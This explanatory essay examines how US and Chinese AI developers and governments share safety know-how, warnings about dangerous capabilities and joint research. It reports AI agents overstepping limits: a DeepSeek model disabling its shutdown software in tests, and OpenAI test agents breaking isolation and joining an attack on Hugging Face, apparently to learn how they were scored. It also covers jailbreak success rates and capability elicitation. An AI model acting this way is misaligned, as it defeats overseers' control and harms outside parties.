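A company that is willing to publish its secrets may still be unable to write down its skills. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on when they meet. He calls the first *concealed knowledge*, which people hide deliberately or leave out because a journal has no room. Disclosing the missing details solves this problem.

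It doesn't reliably solve the other four. With *mismatched salience*, the expert and the learner pay attention to different details, so the expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear. *Ostensive knowledge* is easier to show than describe, such as what a suspicious pattern in a model's behaviour looks like. *Unrecognised knowledge* consists of habits whose importance nobody has noticed. *Uncognised knowledge* covers things people can do without knowing how they do them, such as speaking their own language grammatically.

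Most of the omissions from AI safety reports mix secrecy with skill:

| What is missing | Why it is missing | What would help another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | Mostly secrecy, or little reward for publishing them | A list of what the team tried |
| Training data and settings | Mostly secrecy | The files themselves |
| Instructions to graders | Secrecy or lack of space | The instructions, with marked examples |
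| Treatment of ambiguous results | Partly hard to explain | Judging the same cases together |
| Escalation | Written rules may be secret, and their everyday use is hard to explain | The rules, and time with people who use them |

A developer can therefore disclose a lot before it reaches knowledge that words can't convey. A company that prefers not to share can also use "it's tacit" as an excuse. One way to check whether know-how is really tacit would be to give another team everything in writing and see where it gets stuck.

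Personal contact can also help people believe a result. For about 20 years, a team in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals could vibrate for an exceptionally long time after being struck. Western laboratories couldn't repeat the measurement, and some doubted it. The Russians had first studied sapphire for use in guiding cruise missiles, and they let people think they might have special crystals.

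Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then worked with them for a week in Scotland. They couldn't reproduce the Russians' measurement, even after trying 20 ways of suspending one crystal, but watching him work had convinced them that it was real. They succeeded in 1999, after he returned for another week. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

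American and Chinese developers might similarly need to see how the other side tests for deception before they believe its results. But trust gained this way can be misplaced. The Glasgow physicists stayed confident through months of failure, and a rival who wanted to mislead them might have made just as good a personal impression.

### Repeating a safety audit

A laboratory in Shanghai could download Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, and its published scenarios, then use them to score an open-weight model without contacting Anthropic.

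The laboratory would have more trouble interpreting the scores. For instance, Anthropic found that a model may take fewer drastic actions because it missed some of the opportunities planted for it. Anthropic published this explanation, so other users now know to look for it. Before that, a team could have followed the instructions perfectly and still drawn the wrong conclusion.

Direct contact with researchers would probably help most with cases they haven't yet written about. A team in Shanghai and one at Anthropic could separately mark the same 50 conversations for deception, then discuss their disagreements. Suppose they disagreed about ten. In six, the Shanghai team might have counted a model's false statement as deception while the Anthropic team counted it as an honest mistake. The teams could turn the reason for that difference into a written rule. The other four might depend on judgments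 that neither team could fully explain, and for those, working through more cases together would help more than a longer manual.

A training method such as Peking University's *Safe RLHF* would leave more for the reader to work out. An American team could follow the mathematics but would still need people to rate thousands of answers. If its raters were stricter about medical advice than the Chinese raters, the same limit on expected harm would produce a more cautious model. Sharing the original ratings and instructions could solve much of this. It would be harder to write down how to tell when to distrust a rater or when training has gone subtly wrong.

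### When is an outline enough?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that a state can help a rival build a simple safety device by describing it in outline, because the rival's own engineers can work out the rest. Sharing a complex device requires long contact between experts, during which each side may learn the other's secrets. States therefore find complex devices harder to share, even if both would benefit.

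His best-known example of the simple case is the early Permissive Action Links, nuclear locks that the United States described to the Soviet Union. But if a lock is built deep into a warhead, explaining the lock may require explaining the warhead too.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the same case to suggest that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. But it says that earlier contact between experts can be critical when governments later want to cooperate. A government that avoids all technical contact may not know whom to ask when it needs help.

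Some AI safety methods can clearly be copied from an outline. In Fangcun's tests, a DeepSeek model disabled its shutdown software much less often when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, and anyone who read that instruction in a newspaper could use it. Other methods are closer to Ding's complex case. To monitor AI agents inside a company, engineers need to know which alarms to ignore, how staff normally use the system and who can cut off an agent's access. They would struggle to teach this properly without revealing how the company works.

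Complex methods are easier to share for AI than for nuclear weapons, for two reasons. Researchers can copy a complicated program exactly, whereas Soviet engineers had to build their own locks. Both sides can also practise on an open-weight model that contains neither side's secrets, but American and Soviet engineers had no public warhead to practise on. Ding's theory therefore probably overstates how much teaching a testing method would expose. It applies much better to methods that protect a company's own computers, because a substitute system may behave too differently from the real one to be useful for practice.

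Chinese institutions may also need less help than an American official would expect. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supports Ding's work, quotes him as saying that China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power. It may not do the same in AI, where nobody has comparable experience of what causes the worst accidents.

### How know-how crosses borders

Hiring passes on more know-how than any other channel, because researchers take years of experience to a new employer. Companies can sue over stolen files, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that American trade secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge and skill. It also reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China. Many of them could plausibly work in either the United States or China.

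That figure records where people studied, so it can't show how many have since moved between American and Chinese laboratories. Recent figures on such moves are hard to find, especially for safety researchers. Counts of joint papers are a poor substitute, because people who move tend to write fewer papers with their former colleagues.

Companies can also employ people in the other country. Bucknall and colleagues cite Microsoft Research Asia, founded in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese company that makes open-source models. So experience gained at an American company's laboratory can reach a Chinese competitor without anyone crossing a border or stealing anything.

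Joint projects expose people to a narrower range of each other's work. *The network advantage* (2026), a study of AI research and patents in China, describes co-authored papers as a way of passing on tacit knowledge before it appears in patents. Co-authors have to agree on which results to trust, and may discuss failures that they leave out of the paper. The study doesn't cover safety research, but the same process should apply there.

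Visits and secondments, in which someone works temporarily for another organisation, give governments more control. The host can decide what a visitor sees, and both sides can limit the subject, but too many limits can make the visit useless. The physicists Collins studied often failed to build the laser after a short tour and had to visit again.

American and Chinese specialists have managed this kind of contact in a sensitive field before. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes technical work between Stanford and Chinese nuclear agencies from 2014 to 2020, including work on protection against nuclear terrorism. The two governments also opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. Experts from both countries met there for two days in July 2026, but NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that helped to organise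 the meeting, says that rivalry has derailed official engagement. Personal contact has continued, though a two-day discussion passes on less know-how than years of technical work.

Nonprofit groups can bring researchers together but may not be able to teach them the methods. According to *Collins*, an online summary of Collins's work, no scientist managed to build the laser with help only from a "middle man". An intermediary such as Concordia AI would therefore do more good by introducing two engineers to each other than by passing messages between them.

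### Could code and AI assistants replace contact?

The laser studies may exaggerate the problem for AI, because a physicist had to build the laser, while a developer can download a program and run it the same day. If a team releases its code, data and settings, the files contain much of what researchers once had to visit a lab to learn. Chinese researchers have built on published American alignment methods without in-person help from the people who developed them, and American researchers have done the same with Chinese methods.

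Copied code helps most when its users can easily tell whether it worked. They can see whether a laser produces a beam or a coding model passes its tests. A tool for detecting deceptive models has no such obvious sign of success, because when it reports no deception, there may be none or the tool may have missed it. The tacit knowledge in safety research therefore lies largely in checking results, which is also where copied code helps least.

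AI assistants could help with some of this by writing missing code, suggesting settings and explaining papers to people new to the field. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) goes further, using language models to infer experts' unstated knowledge from their decisions and teach it to novices. In principle, a safety team could give an assistant its past judgments of ambiguous tests and get an explanation of those judgments that no one on the team could have written.

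The assistant would need a record of those judgments, and companies rarely publish one. It could turn a hard-to-explain skill into information a company can choose to disclose. This would make sharing easier but also make the records more valuable to steal.

Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge a machine can hold. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes an argument by Budding that language models can acquire one form of it, because structures inside them influence their answers without being put into words. The paper also agrees with Collins and Thorne that some tacit knowledge belongs to communities rather than individuals. One example is how a company handles a tester's worries. An AI assistant could draft an excellent escalation policy for a Chinese or American developer, but the testers would still have to believe their managers would listen.

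## Should developers tell rivals about dangerous capabilities they discover?

If a developer finds that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, a rival a few months behind will probably soon have a model that can do the same. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects Chinese models to soon pose risks comparable to those of American models, and points out that people could misuse a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. A warning could lead the rival to test its next model more carefully, but it could also help attackers choose which models to try, or show the rival how far behind it is.

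### Four layers of a finding

A finding about a dangerous capability has four parts: that the capability exists, how severe it is, how testers got the model to show it, and how to guard against it. A developer can disclose some of these and keep the others secret.

Suppose a developer tests whether its newest model helps people without specialist training to plan laboratory work on a dangerous virus. With only the internet, 10% of participants produce a plan that experts judge workable. When they can also ask the model ordinary questions, 12% do. The testers then spend a month on elicitation, writing better instructions and connecting the model to scientific software, and the figure rises to 40%.

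| Layer | What the developer could disclose | Value to a rival's safety team | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can help beginners plan this kind of work | Tells it which danger to test for | Some, because it shows that such models are worth trying |
| Severity | 40% made a workable plan, compared with 10% without the model | Helps it decide whether to delay a release | Little, unless the results show where the model helps most |
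| Elicitation | The instructions and software that raised the score from 12% to 40% | Keeps it from underestimating its own model | Very high |
| Protection | Which papers to leave out of training, and how to filter questions | Could save it months of work | Little for the general method, more for the exact list of filtered questions |

The developer could tell a rival that the capability exists, give the overall score and explain the general method of protection. The developer should keep the elicitation method out of any public report. UK AISI and CAISI handled their findings about Kimi K3 in a similar way.

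If the rival then asks its own model only ordinary questions, it will get a score of about 12% and may conclude that the warning was exaggerated. The developer could reduce this risk by saying that ordinary questions miss most of the effect and that its testers needed a month to find the rest. The rival would then know how much testing to do, but not which prompts to use.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters who receives each layer of information. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of publishing its model's weights without noticing the danger. If it does, there is a 4% chance that someone uses the model to cause a disaster, so the overall risk is 2%. If a warning about the capability's existence and severity cuts the chance of a careless release to 20%, the overall risk falls to 0.8%. The publicity might attract attackers, but the warning would do more harm than good only if it raised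 the chance of disaster after a careless release from 4% to more than 10%.

Suppose that publishing the elicitation method as well would cut the chance of a careless release to 10%. Publication would then lower the overall risk only if the chance of misuse after such a release stayed below 8%. A working method could easily double an attacker's chances, and attackers could also use it on models that are already public. If the developer gave the method privately to the rival's testers and it didn't leak, the chance of misuse might stay near 4%, and the overall risk would fall to 0.4%. The case for sharing elicitation methods therefore depends mainly on whether the recipient can keep them secret and would not misuse them itself.

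### When true information is dangerous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *information hazard* in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False rumours can also be dangerous, but correcting them usually helps. An accurate report about a weapon becomes more dangerous as it becomes more detailed.

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out something that people could already have found, which can help an attacker who has many options and may not know which is best. A method for eliciting a dangerous capability from a model is mostly a data hazard, while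 the news that a model can help with a weapon is an idea hazard or an attention hazard.

Public warnings have created attention hazards before, even when they contained no instructions. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The warnings thus influenced what the group tried to do. Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer that al-Qaeda had used in Kabul, and described it in The Atlantic in 2004.

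This is a good reason to avoid dramatic public warnings about a danger that few people have noticed, but a weaker reason for silence about AI and biology, which companies and governments already discuss constantly. Attackers can already read in a newspaper that models may help with biological weapons, so telling a Chinese laboratory the same thing gives them almost no new information. They would learn much more from a public announcement that one downloadable model is much better at helping with such weapons than the others.

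### The example of software flaws

Security researchers face a similar choice when they find a flaw in someone else's software. Most follow *coordinated disclosure*. They tell the maker privately and give it time to write a patch, often 90 days, then publish the flaw so that users know to install the patch. The deadline also pressures makers that would rather ignore the problem.

Privately reporting a software flaw to its maker works because a patch removes the flaw, but a dangerous capability often has no patch. The knowledge that lets a model help with a dangerous virus also lets it help with a vaccine, so removing it may make the model worse at useful work. Several companies' models can acquire the same capability separately, so there may be no single maker to tell. If one company has published its model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. It may never become safe to publish the method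 for eliciting the capability.

The comparison is better for cyberattacks. If a model can find and exploit flaws in common software, the people who maintain that software can patch it before similar models spread. Companies with closed models can also update their filters within hours of a warning. Vaccines and other defences against an engineered disease take far longer to prepare, so a developer might need to warn governments much earlier about a biological capability and keep the details secret for much longer.

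Security researchers already report software flaws privately to developers across the US-China border, but governments can interfere. In late 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. That December, Reuters reported that China's industry ministry had suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too. An American developer that privately warns a Chinese company should therefore assume that the Chinese government may soon hear about it. This matters little unless the warning explains how to produce the dangerous capability.

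### Who hears about a finding

System cards are the most open channel. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the dangerous-capability tests of eight developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could help people with little expertise carry out the main steps of making a biological weapon. Its tests included long virology tasks developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Chinese developers can read such a description and design a similar test, but they usually won't learn the exact tasks or the best ways to draw out the model's performance.

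American companies have a more private channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In March 2025, it announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. No Chinese developer belonged, and neither did xAI. The Forum also publishes general accounts of how developers test whether models can help with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research, so outsiders can learn the outline of its members' methods.

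Governments have their own network of AI institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the European Union. China was not among them. Companies can't be members, so a Chinese developer would have to rely on its government for anything that passed through the network.

Leaving Chinese developers out of these groups makes sense for elicitation methods, since every extra member makes a leak more likely. It makes less sense for protective methods. If one American company discovers that removing a small set of papers from the training data makes a model much less useful to an attacker, the other members might all adopt the change while Chinese companies never hear of it.

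Concordia AI publicly reports on AI risks from inside China. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began in 2025 and tracked models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, it covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and was the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Because the platform tests all the models in the same way, readers can compare them more easily than they could using developers' own reports.

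Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of its platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August, it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests could account for part of the increase, so its direction is more informative than its size.

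The platform can show Chinese developers that a danger exists and how severe it is without revealing an American company's secrets. A Chinese company may also find a warning easier to accept from a Chinese group. DeepSeek went further and paid for an assessment of its own model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, DeepSeek did not review the findings and could not veto them, and the two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. By accepting those terms, DeepSeek showed that it was willing to receive unfavorable findings.

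Gray Swan, an American company, maintains a similar public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It publishes results for 78 model releases but keeps its test questions private. For example, it reports that a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards against chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. A rival can use these figures to see that much stronger safeguards are possible, but not to carry out an attack.

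### What happened after the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how slowly information about a dangerous capability can come out, even when nobody is hiding it from a rival. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

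OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published detailed reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

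Each disclosure revealed a different part of the finding. On 16 July, other companies learned that someone had attacked a platform many of them used. They learned from the reports of 26 August that agents in a test can find ways to communicate, organise themselves and attack an outside company. A laboratory in Beijing that read those reports could check whether its own agents were isolated without knowing how OpenAI's agents had broken in.

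More than five weeks passed between OpenAI's discovery and the detailed reports. Investigators needed some of that time, because agents had sent tens of thousands of messages and an early account could have been wrong. But a short warning to check that agents under test couldn't contact each other would have needed much less investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI privately gave other developers such a warning, or whether any Chinese company received one. Chinese developers had a direct interest in a warning because many publish their models on Hugging Face.

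### The American and Chinese incident channel

Two months after the attack, the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reported that China did not publicly endorse the idea at first. The summit in Washington then ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Late on 25 September, however, the White House published a list of outcomes that included a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

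The announcement left out most of what a person using the channel would need to know. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each government would tell the other. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggested the channel might carry warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world, or explanations that an automated action was not a deliberate attack, while EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) described a way for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models.

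Both descriptions concern something that has already gone wrong, so a developer that found a biological capability in a test might have no incident to report, even though a warning would do the most good then. The wider talks could cover such findings. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

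The governments may have little to send through the channel. In their essay on what the channel should include, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some US states have such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that leading American companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but sets no deadline for reporting them to a regulator.

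China's government has broad power over technology companies but, as Lee and Hedlin point out, divides oversight of AI among several ministries and agencies. An American official with an urgent question might reach someone who had to consult other departments before answering. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts, emergency procedures and a common way of classifying incidents would help both sides establish the facts early in a crisis.

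How early a developer can warn a rival also depends on how quickly it detects the problem. After the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. Even if American law had required OpenAI to tell the government immediately, and the government had told Beijing at once, the warning would have arrived on 20 July at the earliest. Better monitoring inside companies would speed up such warnings more than a faster line between Washington and Beijing.

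By late November 2026, there was no clear public evidence that the channel was working or that either government had used it. Bessent still described it as a plan on 10 November. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, he talked mainly about an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions the dialogue as a way for the two countries to notify each other of threats, but does not report that notifications have begun.

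### Would a warning give too much away?

Developers may worry that a warning will reveal their lead. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, some unreleased American models are said to be far more capable than public ones. If a company warned China about what such a model could do, Chinese developers would learn that the capability was achievable and roughly when the American company had reached it. They might then invest more in similar models. Bostrom calls this kind of danger an *enemy hazard*, because the information makes an adversary stronger.

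The company could avoid most of this by waiting until it released the model. By then, anyone could see roughly what the model could do, so a warning would reveal little about the company's lead. The warning would still be useful, because Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year. If the rival needed two months to run careful tests and change its training data, a warning on release day would leave it months to spare.

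Waiting doesn't work if the company never releases the model, or if the rival is closer than it appears. In those cases, the company could issue a warning that leaves out the model's name and the date of the test, or ask a government institute to issue one without saying whose model prompted it. The rival would have less reason to believe a vague warning, but it could check by testing its own model.

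A warning could also give a rival state more reason to steal a model's weights, for example if the model is exceptionally good at hacking. But companies already announce such capabilities in system cards and marketing, so a short private warning would add little to this risk unless it described an unreleased model.

How a rival would use the warning depends heavily on the danger. Neither government has much to gain from a terrorist group making a new disease or an AI system escaping its developer, so both would probably want to prevent either. But a government may want to use cyberattacks itself. Bessent said in November that American companies' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An official who shares that view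 would have good reason to warn software makers about a new hacking capability before telling Beijing.

The rival may also distrust the warning. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing not to negotiate on AI safety in good faith. Chinese officials have similar suspicions, and Tom's Hardware reports that China has suggested a slowdown could be a way to hold back Chinese AI. An American warning that a new Chinese model is too dangerous to release would sound like another attempt to do that. This is a good reason to send a test with the warning, so that the Chinese developer can run it and see the result for itself.

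The harm from staying silent depends on what the rival already knows. Bessent said Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. But he was arguing for his own proposal, and AI Safety in China reported in September that China's AI regulator had already flagged loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. Beijing would therefore learn little from a general warning, though a specific one could still matter to the people who decide whether to release a model.

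For biological weapons and loss of control, warning a rival about the danger seems safer than leaving it unprepared. A careless release of open weights can't be undone, while a warning reveals at most a few months' lead. Warning the rival could be the more dangerous choice if its government wanted the capability for itself, or if the developer couldn't explain the danger without explaining how to produce it.

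## What joint US–China safety research has been proposed, and what has happened?

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI several times since 2024, but there is no public sign that they have run a safety experiment together. Scientists and former officials who meet unofficially have agreed on research priorities and published joint warnings, though they have mostly left the experiments to individual laboratories.

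### Talks between the governments

Officials from the two countries held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to technology. They issued no joint statement and didn't meet again on the subject while Joe Biden was president.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on Centrum.cz reports. The agreement was a statement of principle that set up no research and gave neither side a way to check what the other did.

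Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026, when the two sides announced a dialogue on AI safety. They signed nothing on AI guardrails at that meeting, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

The dialogue began in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations between the two countries, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it. They discussed AI's risks and benefits, agreed to create the incident channel, and planned another round before the end of the year. The White House said the next one would take place by November. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on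 AI at the time.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, which noted that the United States had not yet published its own. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. This agreement goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, a question raised by Centrum.cz.

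Also on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

The second round of the dialogue was a separate event, which United Daily News dated to 27 November. In a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri wanted the two sides to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. It's unclear whether the round took place, and by early December neither government appeared to have published a result from it. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected could lead to joint research, but none of these accounts mentions a project, a budget or a participating laboratory.

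The governments also disagree about the United Nations' role in such work. In September, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to have a central role, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, with two Chinese experts among its 40 members. The American government has called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN mandate and competence", according to AI Safety in China. Research that depends on the UN would therefore face American opposition from the start.

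### Talks between unofficial experts

People outside government can meet even when officials won't. Diplomats call these meetings *Track II* dialogues, and talks between governments *Track I*. Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in ChinaTalk.

The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants have included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. They met near Oxford in October 2023, and in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai over the next two years. In Beijing, they named five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its developers. In Venice, they called AI safety a global public good and asked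 governments to fund independent research on verification. The meetings produced statements but no experiments, though a laboratory could turn each of the five prohibitions into a test.

The Singapore Consensus is a shared research agenda. Researchers from American and Chinese institutions helped write the first edition after a conference in Singapore in April 2025. It divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It doesn't assign the work, so American and Chinese laboratories could duplicate each other's research without knowing it.

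The International AI Safety Report involves no new experiments, but it gives both countries a common account of what researchers know, which would save time for anyone planning a joint project.

Only Chinese institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its main task as representing China in international discussions. The association began in February 2025 with an event alongside an AI summit in Paris. Its leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Singer, Elmgren and Guest say the government supports the association, but its exact relationship with the state is unclear.

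In mid-2025, the association showed few signs of testing models itself, as the American and British institutes do. Some of its members do run tests, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues report that these tests cover risks ranging from harm to China's national image to help with making dangerous chemicals, and that their quality is sometimes hard to judge. An American laboratory could find a partner through the association, but would then need to arrange the research with that member.

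Singer and colleagues think Chinese experts helped make safety a legitimate subject for policy in China by taking part in a British summit in 2023 and in a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They also suspect that Beijing backs the association largely because it wants a place in global discussions. If so, it may be satisfied with attending meetings and see little need to fund the research that experts propose there.

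### What experts think could work

Before the September summit, Kimmel asked two groups to rate 12 possible topics for a government dialogue on AI safety. One group had taken part in official US–China talks under Barack Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was involved in Track II work on AI safety. Both groups scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that government talks would lead to meaningful progress) and value (its importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

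Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former participants in official talks rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. These were nuclear risk, which the two presidents had already discussed in 2024, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

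On a five-point scale, "above 50%" presumably means an average score above the midpoint, not that talks are more likely than not to succeed. The number of respondents in each group is also unclear. In a group of eight, one person changing a score from 1 to 5 would raise the average by half a point, so small differences between topics may mean little.

The groups' experience probably explains much of their disagreement. The former officials have watched official talks collapse and know many ways for them to fail. Track II participants are likely to believe in Track II talks already, and they can discuss a problem for years without having to get a government to sign anything. The former officials' experience seems more relevant to predicting what two governments will agree to. Their scores are less useful for judging whether two universities could run an experiment, because Kimmel asked about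 government dialogue.

Four topics ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility with value: the risk that AI helps people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state groups such as terrorists; and nuclear risk. The former officials must have rated the feasibility of the first three at 50% or lower, so these topics ranked highly because of their value, the Track II group's optimism, or both. Kimmel defends them by arguing that experts can discuss the threats technically and that the two governments' interests generally align.

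Kimmel recommends a working group that starts with easy forms of information sharing and moves on to technical cooperation. He wants governments to ask companies, academics and safety organisations for advice before the talks. After the May summit, the US government invited public comments on a new US–China trade board, and Kimmel suggests that it do the same for AI. The responses could help negotiators find research questions that neither country can answer alone.

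### Comparing the proposals

Most proposals name a subject but omit the details that determine whether a project is possible. The table gives one plausible version of each.

| Proposal | Task | Participants | What they exchange | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Try to fool a method that measures the computing power used in training | University engineers | Designs, code and successful attacks | Publish the code and test it on spare hardware |
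| Shared tests | Test the same open-weight model in both countries | University laboratories, with official testers as advisers | Test software, transcripts and scores | Each side uses its own computers |
| Mutual recognition | Accept the other country's test results | Regulators and official testers | Test reports and marking rules | Repeat a random sample of tests |
| Biological misuse | Compare ways to stop models from helping with weapons | Government institutes and biosecurity specialists | General methods and overall scores | Exclude data on viruses and elicitation methods |
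| Open-source flaws | Use AI to find and patch flaws in common software | Security researchers and the software's maintainers | Reports of flaws and proposed patches | Tell the maintainers first |

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification as one of the lowest-risk areas for joint research, and researchers could do much of the work in public. It would be most useful if the two countries agreed to limit something, because they would then need to check compliance. They have made no such agreement on AI training, but researchers could still develop the methods now, since negotiators are unlikely to accept a limit that nobody knows how to verify.

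Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab has suggested exploring mutual recognition, but regulators would have little to recognise yet. China's binding rules don't require companies to assess what their models can do, and CAICT has published its results without naming the models, so a foreign regulator can't accept them for any particular model. CAICT's published results for 2025 also covered only false statements and the security of coding models, which are far from the worst dangers.

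The two governments have a clearer common purpose in preventing biological misuse, since neither wants terrorists to make a new disease. Zhang Yaqin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said in a lecture that the threat of people misusing AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons had already risen from "low" to "medium". Deciding what to exchange is difficult. Sharing an overall score or a general way of filtering dangerous questions would reveal little, but researchers comparing safeguards in depth would soon want to discuss the attacks that defeated them.

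Fixing open-source software would benefit both countries immediately, because their companies use much of the same code. However, a flaw is useful to an intelligence service until someone patches it. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help, but says the work would require close cooperation. A project could avoid part of the problem by sending each report straight to the software's maintainers. But the project couldn't guarantee that participants reported every flaw they found, and the Chinese government might also expect to hear about flaws promptly, as it did with Log4j.

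### A shared test, step by step

Suppose university teams in Shanghai and Berkeley want to know how often an open-weight model disables software meant to shut it down. Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek give both teams reason to take the question seriously.

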